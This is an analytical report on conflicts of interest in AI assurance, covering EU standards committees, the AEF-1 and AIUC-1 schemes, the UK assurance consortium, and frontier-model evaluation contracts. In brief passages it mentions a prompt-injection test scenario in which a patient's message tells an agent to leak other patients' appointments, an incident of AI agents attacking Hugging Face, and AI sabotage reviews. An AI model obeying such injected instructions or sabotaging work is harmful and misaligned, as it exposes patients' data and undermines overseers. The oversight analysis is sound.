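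These interests may favour a strict or a lax standard, depending partly on whether developers have to buy certification. Suppose an assurance firm makes £8,000 in profit per client from a certificate based on documents and £30,000 from one based on thorough testing. If certification is voluntary, 500 developers might buy the first certificate but only 60 the second, so firms would make £4m in total under the lax standard and £1.8m under the strict one. If the law required all 500 to buy whichever certificate the standard described, firms would still make £4m under the lax standard but £15m under the strict one. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why assurance firms would tend to want easy standards in a voluntary market and demanding ones in a compulsory market. Developers would pay for the certificates, so they would have more reason to resist a demanding standard once it was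 compulsory.

### How payment and standard-writing compound

A weak standard makes it easier for a checker to please the client that pays it. In the earlier model's starting example, the checker gained only £0.2m by being lenient, because the expected cost of exposure was £1m.

Now suppose the standard requires only that the developer have a written procedure for rereading messages. The auditor knows that nobody follows the procedure at weekends, but can truthfully report that the developer meets the standard. The report will still be accurate if a patient later comes to harm. If the weaker standard cuts the chance of exposure from 5% to 1%, the expected cost of exposure falls to £0.2m and the gain from leniency rises to £1m. The expected cost may fall further if a court accepts that the auditor did everything a recognised standard required.

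Professional pride is also less of an obstacle. Staff who would refuse to sign a false report may be willing to sign a true but uninformative one. Penalties for false reports would not help either, because nobody has made a false statement.

Payment by developers can in turn affect what assurance firms say on the committees. A firm that argues for a harder test may be doing so in front of current or future clients. The public cannot see which firms argue for harder tests, because CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else took part or whom they work for. Firms therefore have a reason to keep quiet, although Corporate Europe Observatory reports no case of an assurance firm doing so.

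A weak clause also does more damage than a single lenient report, because it affects every product checked against it. Likewise, a precise standard could make many checkers more honest. If it required publishing the result of a test on at least 560 urgent messages that the developer had never seen, an auditor who used 50 it had already seen would be breaking a clear rule, which would be easier to expose than poor judgement.

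### The case for letting assurance firms take part

Standards committees need the knowledge of people who test AI for a living. The European Commission argues that turning the AI Act into technical specifications requires technical experts with industry experience. Members of its own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, but the Commission says the same rule would exclude AI developers from JTC 21. A similar rule would exclude most assurance firms, because they sell checks based on the standards.

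A committee of outsiders might write a rule that nobody can apply, such as one requiring proof that SortWell never misses an urgent message. A tester would point out that no finite test can prove this. Even if SortWell made no mistakes on 560 urgent messages, the tester could be only 95% confident that its true miss rate was below about 0.5%. A workable rule would set a maximum miss rate and the level of confidence required.

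Assurance firms and developers share the standards work with other interests. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the JTC 21 working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Trade unions, consumer groups and environmental groups also take part with EU funding. These bodies can join the discussions but cannot vote, and their budgets are small. The trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards in all fields.

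A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 tested these safeguards. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited 42001 at SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. Other members objected that 42001 concerns organisations, while the Act regulates products. They also objected that it focuses on risk to the organisation, which could let a company weigh people's rights against its profits.

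The argument delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission then ruled 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 has drafted a separate standard, which ILNAS lists as prEN 18286. The objectors succeeded, but they had the support of the Commission, a public authority that could refuse to approve the result. The same expert said that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the concept of risk until it came up in Europe. Outside the EU, certifiers can keep selling 42001 certificates without the Commission's approval.

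## What do standards written by evaluators and certifiers themselves require?

Organisations that check AI systems wrote and published AEF-1 and AIUC-1, so neither standard needed the votes of national bodies, as an ISO standard does. AEF-1 sets conditions for evaluators, such as which financial ties they must disclose. AIUC-1 sets requirements for AI products, and a company whose product meets them receives a certificate.

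### AEF-1's conditions for evaluators

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025 and says that Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, founded and chairs the Forum. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers at the Forum's launch from the research organisation RAND, METR, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), SecureBio and other groups.

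SecureBio tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, and whether developers' safeguards would stop them. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and explains in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* how it meets the standard:

- **Access:** It tests unreleased models in a form as close as possible to the one the public will get. It also asks for versions without safety filters, to find out what a model could do if someone got round them. If its access was too limited for a sound judgement, its public report states this.
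- **Payment:** It asks some companies to cover the cost of the tests and takes no money from others. Payment never depends on the results.
- **Disclosure:** Its reports state who funded the work, if anyone did, and any other relevant conflicts of interest.
- **Publication:** It chooses its methods and writes its own reports. Developers see a report in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any removal affects its conclusions.

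SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, the developer may have trained it on the test. Rules like these would prevent SortWell's developer from tuning its product to a tester's messages.

Banning payment by results removes only the most direct pressure on evaluators. A developer can still pay in full for a harsh report and hire someone else next time, and *aV* in the earlier model represents that loss of future business. SecureBio asks for its costs at most, so it has little profit to lose, but it could lose access to unreleased models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to frontier developers, therefore asks for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after unflattering findings. An evaluator cannot secure either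 of these just by following AEF-1.

Freedom to publish is also limited in practice. Anthropic let METR share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much they must take on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves.

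### Gaps in AEF-1's disclosure rules

AEF-1 includes a checklist for evaluators to publish with their results. One question is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an evaluator can truthfully answer "no" about someone who left the developer last month or is waiting for a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

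This has already happened. One of the people on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered "no" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in a list that Bak-Coleman cites as his source, but the checklist had not asked about them. In another case, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

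AEF-1 bars a developer from having organisational or financial control over its evaluator, but this clause does not cover the developer's competitors. It would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. If a competitor holds shares in the evaluator, the evaluator only has to disclose them. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

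Bak-Coleman also objects that no question on the checklist would reveal shares held by an evaluator's sister, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

AEF-1 has a general clause that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and a pending job offer from the developer is plainly relevant. But the clause lets evaluators decide which of their own ties are relevant, and research by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore suggests that people are poor judges of this. A question about jobs, consulting and offers over the past four years would be easy to add.

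### How a product gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15m from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic. Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, METR and elsewhere. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending emails or making purchases with little supervision. It has more than 50 requirements, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

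Suppose SortWell's developer adds an agent that books appointments for urgent patients, and a hospital wants to see an AIUC-1 certificate before buying it. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes most of the process from the viewpoint of Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved as an auditor. It usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. **Scoping:** The developer chooses which agent to submit.
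2. **Finding gaps:** AIUC's staff compare the developer's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard.
3. **Fixing gaps:** AIUC's staff help the developer write missing policies and make technical changes.
4. **Testing:** AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios. One might be a patient's message with a hidden instruction to reveal other patients' appointments.
5. **Audit:** An auditor that the developer has chosen from AIUC's approved firms examines the evidence and writes a report.
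6. **Certificate:** AIUC issues a certificate that lasts 12 months. To keep it, the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months, as Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains.
7. **Insurance:** The developer can buy a policy that covers losses caused by the agent. AIUC designs and prices the policy, and a licensed insurer issues it and pays the claims.

The developer pays for the certification and any insurance. Mindgard reports that there is no list price and that the cost depends on the size of the deployment, the auditor chosen and how many gaps need fixing.

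The third and fourth steps are in tension because AIUC tests the safeguards it has just helped to improve. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier of management systems may not sell advice on those systems. According to a consultancy's listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace, impartiality rules similarly stop AIUC-1's auditors from preparing clients for the audit. But AIUC does prepare clients, and its role matters more than the auditors' because it runs the tests and issues the certificate.

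The help probably makes some agents safer, and a developer that fixes a real fault before the test does what customers would want. But AIUC's staff know the tests and may steer the developer towards passing them. SecureBio avoids this by withholding answers and scoring information from the companies whose models it tests.

### What the auditors add

Schellman (2026) describes its role as collecting evidence, reporting on it and guiding clients through certification, while AIUC runs the technical evaluations. Sensiba, another auditor, says the auditor must also review the agent's code, settings and activity logs. This work is useful because if SortWell's developer claimed that a nurse approves every booking, the auditor could check that claim against the logs.

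AIUC-1's auditors depend on both the client and AIUC. Clients choose the auditor, so auditors have the usual incentive to be lenient. AIUC accredits the auditors, and one of them, Sensiba, had only provisional accreditation during its "witness audit", in which the accreditor watches an auditor at work. An auditor that said AIUC's tests were too easy would be criticising the company that lets it sell AIUC-1 audits.

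Zeltser observes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 has no outside accreditation body. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, can seek accreditation from an outside body such as UKAS.

### The case against AIUC's combination of roles

AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, thinks this combination of roles raises the most important question about the certificate. Zack Korman, a security researcher, has argued that it creates a conflict of interest at every step.

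An easy test lets AIUC issue more certificates, and each company it certifies is a potential insurance customer. As the author of the standard, AIUC can also favour requirements that suit its own tests. If AIUC refused to certify SortWell's agent, it would lose the certification business and the chance to sell a policy.

Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies that issuers paid before 2008. AIUC's conflict is worse in one respect, since the agencies did not also sell insurance against default on the bonds they rated. But AIUC's founders argue that insurance makes their model safer, because AIUC would bear the losses if agents it had certified caused damage. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo, presents the link to insurance through Lloyd's of London as changing the incentives.

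AIUC does not pay the claims, as Mindgard explains, and this weakens the argument. It works as an agent for licensed insurers, reportedly including Beazley. It earns commission on the premiums, and may earn more if the insurer's policies as a group are profitable.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year, and AIUC receives 20% of that plus 10% of the insurer's profit on all its AIUC policies. A sound agent leads to $30,000 of claims on average, which leaves the insurer $50,000 after AIUC's commission. AIUC earns $25,000, made up of its $20,000 commission and $5,000 of the profit. A dangerous agent leads to $120,000 of claims, so the insurer loses $40,000. AIUC's share of the overall profit falls by $4,000, but it keeps its $20,000 commission, so it is $16,000 better off than if it had refused the certificate.

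AIUC earns less from the dangerous agent than from the sound one, so its founders are right that it has some stake in the outcome. It also has a longer-term reason to be careful, because an insurer that keeps losing money will stop backing the policies. If AIUC depends on one or two insurers, the risk of losing one could matter more than the commission.

However, an insurer can profit from covering a dangerous agent if it charges a high enough premium. Selling insurance therefore gives AIUC a reason to judge the risk accurately, but not necessarily to refuse a certificate. The hospital would see the certificate but not the premium, which reflects AIUC's judgment of the risk. AIUC also faces no claims if a certified company doesn't buy a policy. Even when there is a policy, it pays only if someone makes a successful claim, and a patient who never learns why an appointment came late is unlikely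 to make one.

Insurance could still provide failure counts, which other AI assurance providers lack. An insurer that pays claims on hundreds of certified agents would learn how often each kind fails. If AIUC published those figures, customers could begin to tell whether a certificate predicts fewer failures.

More than 100 people, including Dattani, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity when it appeared in September 2026. The letter states that evaluators working inside frontier developers should have no other significant commercial business with them. This requirement does not apply to certifying ordinary AI products, but AIUC would struggle to meet it if the company both evaluated and insured a frontier developer.

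### Who helped write AIUC-1

AIUC consults a group of corporate security chiefs. The group had over 60 members in February 2026, according to Schellman, and later more than 250, according to Sensiba. Most of them work for large companies that buy AI products, which gives them good reason to want demanding tests. This is an advantage over JTC 21, the European AI committee, where campaigners feared that technology companies had too much influence.

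But some contributors build the products that the standard covers. Mindgard's list of companies that gave technical advice includes Microsoft, the software company UiPath and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, as well as the bank JPMorgan Chase. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that also contributed, names others, including Google Cloud, Stanford and MIT.

ElevenLabs advised on AIUC-1, was the first company to gain the certificate and bought the first insurance policy based on it, though it was not the auditor. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. In January 2026 AIUC added a large set of requirements for voice agents. ElevenLabs probably knows as much as anyone about how such agents fail, but it also has to meet whatever requirements AIUC writes. None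 of the accounts of AIUC-1 shows which contributor asked for what, so an outsider cannot tell whether ElevenLabs made the rules for voice agents stricter or easier.

### The link with SOC 2

In autumn 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2. SOC 2 covers how SortWell's developer protects data in general, and AIUC-1 would test whether the booking agent can be tricked into revealing that data.

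The pairing benefits both organisations commercially. Many business customers already ask for SOC 2 reports, so AIUC gains a way to reach them, and accountants gain a new service to sell. The accounting firms Schellman, BDO and Grant Thornton already audit against AIUC-1. A developer could save time by using one firm for both checks, but the firm would then lose two fees if it upset the developer.

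Zeltser warns that competition to offer "fast and easy" SOC 2 work could affect AIUC-1 audits too. AIUC is not an accounting firm, so the AICPA's ordinary peer reviews would not cover the technical tests, which are the main thing AIUC-1 adds to SOC 2.

### Can a client fail, and would anyone know?

AEF-1 sets no pass mark for AI models, so a developer cannot fail an AEF-1 evaluation. If SecureBio reported that a model gives dangerous help with biology, readers would have to decide whether that is acceptable. The evaluator has no certificate to sell, which removes one temptation. But a developer can truthfully advertise that its model had an AEF-1 evaluation, even if the results were bad.

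A client can in principle fail AIUC-1, but it gets help fixing its gaps before the tests begin, and Mindgard found no published procedure for handling clients that fail a quarterly test. A high pass rate would not prove that AIUC is lenient, because clients prepare. Publishing how many agents fail at the first attempt would be more informative.

The client also has a lot of control over what AIUC-1 covers. Zeltser notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a company decides what counts as one and which of its agents to submit. SortWell's developer could certify an agent that only suggests appointments, and put the badge on a web page that also advertises another that books them.

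Outsiders can see more of an AEF-1 evaluation than of an AIUC-1 audit. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate. An AIUC-1 client receives a certificate, a full audit report and a badge to show customers, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies display the badge in its public registry, which shows who passed but not who tried and failed, and the badge doesn't include the auditor's findings. Zeltser advises customers to ask which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest three-monthly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

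### Who can change the standards or punish a breach?

The Forum's members wrote AEF-1, so the evaluators it binds can also relax it. AIUC controls AIUC-1 and revises it every three months. This schedule lets AIUC respond quickly to new kinds of attack, which matters for agents that change from month to month. It also gives contributors regular chances to argue against requirements their own products would struggle to meet.

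Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves. The Forum's letter names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. It also calls for conditions like AEF-1's to be "standardized, codified, and enforced", which suggests that enforcement is still mostly missing. For now, an evaluator that breaks AEF-1 mainly risks embarrassment. Bak-Coleman's criticisms show that this risk is real, because critics can compare a published checklist with an evaluator's staff list and funding, although they can check only ties that are already public.

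AIUC-1's auditors face a stronger check, since AIUC could presumably withdraw the accreditation they need to sell the audits. No accreditor oversees AIUC itself. The insurer behind its policies may be the outsider best placed to discipline it, because the insurer pays when certified agents cause insured losses and can stop backing the policies.

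## What is the UK government building, and who has a seat?

AEF-1 and AIUC-1 have no public authority behind them. The UK government wants to make AI assurance a recognised profession, with a code of ethics, agreed skills and probably a register of practitioners. It published this plan, its roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance, in September 2025, and launched a consortium in June 2026 to do the first year's work. The scheme is voluntary, and several members of the consortium could profit from its recommendations.

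### Four barriers

The UK government named quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the four barriers facing outside assurance providers.

Customers cannot easily judge a provider's quality. Various certificates are meant to show that someone is competent in AI assurance, but in September 2025 no UKAS-accredited body issued any of them. Many technical standards were also unfinished, so it was unclear what providers should measure AI systems against.

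A good assurer may need to understand machine learning, law and governance, and few people know all three. The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute, to study what auditors need to know, and they found that firms trained auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

Providers also struggle to get information. SortWell's tester might need anything from a few policy documents to the inner workings of the model. A developer may withhold information because it wants to protect commercial secrets, puts its product launch first, or doesn't realise that the product is risky. Sharing too much may create a security problem. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which outsiders can test a model without taking it away. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit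 OpenMined have piloted one.

New AI abilities need new tests, but companies have little commercial reason to invent them. Britain also has few places where developers and assurers can do research together.

### Why the government started with people

The government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. It could certify or register the person who tests SortWell, certify the method that person uses, or accredit the firm that employs them. It left certifying AI products out of scope, so a doctor's surgery couldn't use any of these options to find out whether SortWell itself works.

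The government chose to start with the qualifications of people who work in AI assurance. This would let firms show customers that their staff were qualified, and BCS, the professional body for IT, had already called for a register. But the government thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, because a profession needs courses and exams, and it was unclear where AI assurance ended and fields such as cybersecurity began.

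Certifying methods would make checks more consistent, but it can be slow and expensive. The government cited a survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. AI assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client. A certificate could lead people to think experts agree on a method when they do not, and it could make firms slower to improve that method.

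Accrediting firms had similar problems. There were few standards to accredit them against, and their services varied too much for one set of requirements.

The field's immaturity is also a problem for the route the government chose. If experts disagree about how to test a product like SortWell, they will probably disagree about what a qualified tester should know. But some professional duties do not depend on technical standards. A tester can disclose a job offer from SortWell's developer, or refuse a fee that depends on the result, whichever test proves best.

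### UKAS's pilot

Accreditation advanced quickly in one part of the market, the certification of companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. UKAS was already running its pilot for these certifiers and watched them at work in the UK, the US, China and India. The first seven certifiers included BSI, ISOQAR, LRQA and Schellman, which also audits against AIUC-1.

BSI gained the first accreditation on 17 November 2025, eleven weeks after the government called the market too immature for this route (BSI, 2025). ISOQAR followed by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has since announced its own accreditation. The pilot is over, and UKAS now handles applications as part of its normal operations, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

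UKAS has also begun to accredit certificates for individuals. The certification company PECB (2026) announced that in August it became the first body accredited by UKAS to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems. Employers can therefore already ask for an accredited AI qualification that the government's consortium did not design.

These accreditations only partly undermine the government's claim of immaturity, because they all concern how companies manage AI, not how well their products work. The government's caution still looks reasonable for product tests.

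### An £11 million fund

The government also promised £11m for new ways to assure highly capable AI systems. The money is meant for the eight sectors of its industrial strategy, according to DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025). The fund is about twenty times the size of a 2024 government challenge that paid four teams to develop ways of auditing AI for bias, but only about 1% of what the British AI assurance industry adds to the economy in a year.

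Progress on the AI Assurance Innovation Fund has been slow. The UK government's January update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), repeated that applications would open in the spring. In March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the fund in a written answer about protecting consumers. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed it as active in late July but still described the spending in the future tense. The government does not appear to have announced any awards since.

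Grants could give assurance firms some income that does not come from developers. A firm could use one to build a harder test for SortWell without first finding a client who wanted it. But the grant would pay for inventing the test, and the firm would still need developers to buy it.

### What the consortium has to produce

DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium for an initial period of one year, and BCS leads it. Emma McGuigan, a technologist, is the chair, and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, is vice-chair. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* divides the work into five parts:

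- **Skills:** a framework of what assurance professionals need to know, which takes account of related fields such as cybersecurity and internal audit.
- **Ethics:** a voluntary code with government backing that covers behaviour, independence and accountability, and a process for registering the people who follow it.
- **Information:** a map of what providers need to see for each kind of check, which will inform guidelines for the companies that hire them.
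- **International standards:** recommendations on data standards and on making British qualifications compatible with other countries' systems. This part will draw on BCS's own standards work.
- **Building the profession:** recommendations on how to expand the industry in Britain and abroad, and on the route to a formally recognised profession.

In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the trade body techUK says it expects auditing to be the first specialism to get a professional certificate.

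By early December 2026, nearly halfway through its year, the consortium did not appear to have published any of this work. In September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, was still making the general case for a more professional AI industry at a Scottish technology conference (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). The government also changed in the meantime, and in July Narayan moved to a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but remains responsible for AI.

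### What each member brings and could gain

The consortium's eight founding members are six organisations and two individuals. techUK leads a separate industry advisory group. The gains in the table are inferences from what each member does, not claims about its motives.

| Member | What it contributes | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| BCS | Experience of professional standards and certification | Members, and fees for exams and registration |
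| UKAS | Knowledge of how to judge whether a checker is competent and impartial | More applicants for accreditation, who pay its fees |
| BSI | Experience of writing standards and auditing against them | Customers for its certification, testing and training |
| National Physical Laboratory | Expertise in accurate, repeatable measurement | Work for its new Centre for AI Measurement and demand for its tests |
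| Ada Lovelace Institute | Research on assurance and a public-interest view | Influence, and the adoption of its own proposals |
| Chartered Quality Institute | Knowledge of quality management | A new field of work for its members |
| Adam Leon Smith, independent expert | Links with specialists abroad | Professional standing |
| Wendy Hall, independent expert | Academic knowledge of computer science | Influence on policy |
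| techUK (advisory group) | Knowledge of how companies build, buy and check AI | Rules that its members find cheap to follow, and more business for those that sell assurance |

BCS has the most obvious interest in the outcome. In its policy recommendations, it asks the government to require AI practitioners to register with a professional body, and it now leads the group that will advise on registration. If 6,000 people, about half the industry's workforce, each paid a hypothetical fee of £150 a year, a register would bring in £900,000 annually. BCS might not run the register, and someone with experience of professional registers has to do the advisory work. But a different leader would find it easier to conclude that a register was unnecessary.

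McGuigan and both independent experts are also fellows of BCS, so even the independent experts have a tie to the organisation in charge. Fellowship is a professional honour and a fairly weak tie, so it is no reason to expect them to follow BCS's wishes.

UKAS has to judge BSI's competence and impartiality as a certifier while also working with it on what a competent assurer should know. BSI's chief executive, Susan Taylor Martin, welcomed the chance to help build the skills framework and said international standards were the way to build confidence in AI. If the framework gives a lot of weight to ISO/IEC 42001, more people will want BSI's training and more certifiers will want UKAS's accreditation. But ignoring the standard would be odd, since it is the main one British certifiers now use.

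The National Physical Laboratory also has a role in both standards and testing, since it tested live facial recognition for the police. It probably stands to gain from standards that require measurement, because measurement is its strength.

The Ada Lovelace Institute is the only core member that campaigns for the public interest. It had already made seven recommendations for professionalising assurance in *Going pro?* (2025), written with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. It therefore has some stake in the success of professionalisation, but it still criticises current practice. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that the institute found limited evidence that current assurance methods work. The institute also warned that much AI governance relies on organisations assessing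 themselves and choosing what to disclose.

No consumer group, patients' group, trade union or insurer is a core member, although these organisations rely on the results or represent people who do. Some may be among the observers, whom BCS does not name. Specialist assurance start-ups have no core seats either. This makes the consortium less dominated by industry than the European AI standards committee seems to be, at least in its formal membership.

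techUK may have more influence than its advisory role suggests. It calls itself a "delivery partner" and wants companies' experience to inform every part of the work. Its members include AI developers, AI buyers and assurance firms, whose interests differ. For example, a tester would want the information map to include SortWell's error logs, while its developer might prefer to keep them private. If techUK settles such disagreements among its members first, the consortium may hear only the compromise.

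### Growth and quality

The government wants the consortium to improve assurance and expand the industry. Ministers repeatedly cite the higher of the two projections for the market's size in 2035. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*, the consortium will also "advocate for the AI assurance profession and its adoption".

These aims often go together. Customers who cannot tell a careful check from a careless one will not pay extra for care, so careful firms struggle and some customers buy nothing. A qualification that reliably identified careful testers would help careful firms and probably increase total sales.

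The aims conflict when a stricter rule would reduce the industry's revenue. For example, the consortium could consider banning firms from advising a developer on a system they also audit. The ban could make checks more independent, but it could also reduce the market estimate that ministers quote, because that estimate includes consulting. Entry requirements raise the same problem. A two-day course might put 3,000 people on the register within a year, while a demanding exam might admit 300. Ministers could announce the larger number immediately, but finding out whether those 3,000 people did good work could take years.

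An organisation that promotes a profession has a reason to play down the profession's failures. If a registered auditor carelessly passed SortWell, publicising the case would warn customers but could damage confidence in the whole register. The consortium could reduce this conflict by recommending that one body promote the profession and another investigate complaints.

### No rule on who chooses or pays

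The roadmap sets no rule on who selects or pays an assurance provider, and conflicts of interest are not among the four barriers it lists. SortWell's developer could support every measure in the roadmap and still interview five testers, hire the most lenient one and drop that tester after a bad report.

The code of ethics could still help by banning fees that depend on the result and requiring testers to report any limits on what they examined. A junior tester whose manager wanted to soften a finding would then have a professional reason to refuse. Testers would also risk more personally if they were caught breaking the code, because they could lose their registration.

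But that threat may be small. If a registration is worth £100,000 in future pay and the chance of exposure is 5%, a lenient tester expects to lose only £5,000. A tester could easily lose more than that by upsetting their employer's largest client. The code would deter leniency more if someone inspected registered testers' work, but BCS's plan assigns no one to do this. And because registration is voluntary, a firm could give the work to an unregistered tester.

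The register itself could create another weakness. The consortium is considering how the profession should treat internal assurance, which a developer's own employees carry out, alongside third-party assurance. If both kinds of assurer used the same title, a surgery might see that a "registered AI assurance professional" had approved SortWell without realising the person worked for its developer.

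The information map may do more to limit developers' influence. If it listed weekend messages and error logs as necessary for testing a product like SortWell, a developer that withheld them would have to explain why, and the tester could point out the gap without seeming difficult. So far, the government has promised only to explore ways to put the resulting guidelines into practice.

### Is voluntary enough?

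The government defends voluntary measures by arguing that it is too early for compulsory ones. If it required audits before anyone had agreed how to do them, companies might buy many poor ones. A code and a skills framework are easier to revise than a law, and any later law would need qualified people to carry out the checks. In a Commons answer in May 2026, Narayan described assurance as one of three parts of the government's approach, along with the AI Security Institute and regulation of AI where people use it.

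Commercial pressure could make a voluntary scheme hard to avoid. techUK reports that investors now ask for evidence of assurance, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. If hospitals bought only products checked by registered testers, SortWell's developer would have to hire one. But techUK gives no figures for how common these demands are, and some of its members would benefit from them.

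The accountants' body ICAEW welcomed the attention to independence, competence and ethics. ICAEW's head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah, pointed out in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that ISAE 3000, a standard accountants use to check things other than past financial accounts, can already apply to AI. She left open whether it needs additions. Her point is fair, but ICAEW's members would have an advantage over start-ups if customers came to expect a standard that accountants already know.

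In the blog post *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, wildandempty called the plan a sensible first step but warned that careless companies could ignore it while companies that value their reputations bore the cost. The post proposes compulsory triggers for audits, a standard report format, surprise sampling and rotation of auditors. The standard format would be especially useful because it could work without a legal mandate. If every report on a product like SortWell stated the miss rate, the number of urgent messages and anything the developer withheld, customers could compare testers and notice the lenient ones. The case for rotation is weaker because it has a mixed record in financial auditing.

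Others want legislation. Experts told a parliamentary inquiry in 2025 that Britain's light regulation would not protect people's rights, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, the group of MPs and peers that ran the inquiry, agreed. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, it called for an AI bill, a new regulator and strong penalties for companies whose AI damages human rights.

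The committee also objected that AI developers can too easily pass legal responsibility to the organisations that use their products. Making this harder could affect assurance even without a rule about who pays for it. At present, the surgery might have to compensate a patient whose urgent message SortWell missed. If SortWell's developer had to pay instead, it would have more reason to want a tester who finds the fault before the product goes on sale.

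## On what terms do outside evaluators work with frontier developers today?

Britain's planned register would change little for tests of the most capable AI models, because their developers decide who may test them before release. Many evaluators are non-profits, and some refuse developers' money, but they still depend on developers for early access to models, enough time to test them, inside information and permission to publish.

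In the earlier model, a checker is tempted to be lenient when reporting bad news could lose it future work, whose value is *V*. An unpaid evaluator makes no profit from the work, but the developer may still not invite it back. If a developer shut METR out, METR could no longer study models that almost nobody outside the company sees, and it might lose influence, donors and recruits. Outsiders cannot repeat METR's tests on those models, so they would struggle to catch a softened finding.

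An evaluator can avoid this dependence by testing a model after its release, as any customer can, and publishing what it likes, but that may be too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

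### Contracts and test windows

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Developers usually treated a test as a one-off and often updated their systems without inviting the evaluator back. Developers' reports on new models sometimes did not name the evaluator, so readers could not ask it for more detail. The survey places the best work of the time, including METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, at the lowest of four levels of assurance, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company tells it. Some of the survey's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from better terms, but OpenAI's own documents support the survey's account of restrictive contracts.

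OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. Evaluators needed written approval before publishing research from the work. OpenAI treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreements as confidential, so an evaluator that thought the terms unfair might have needed permission to explain why. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but an evaluator and a developer may disagree about whether a finding is accurate. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular all published reports after such reviews.

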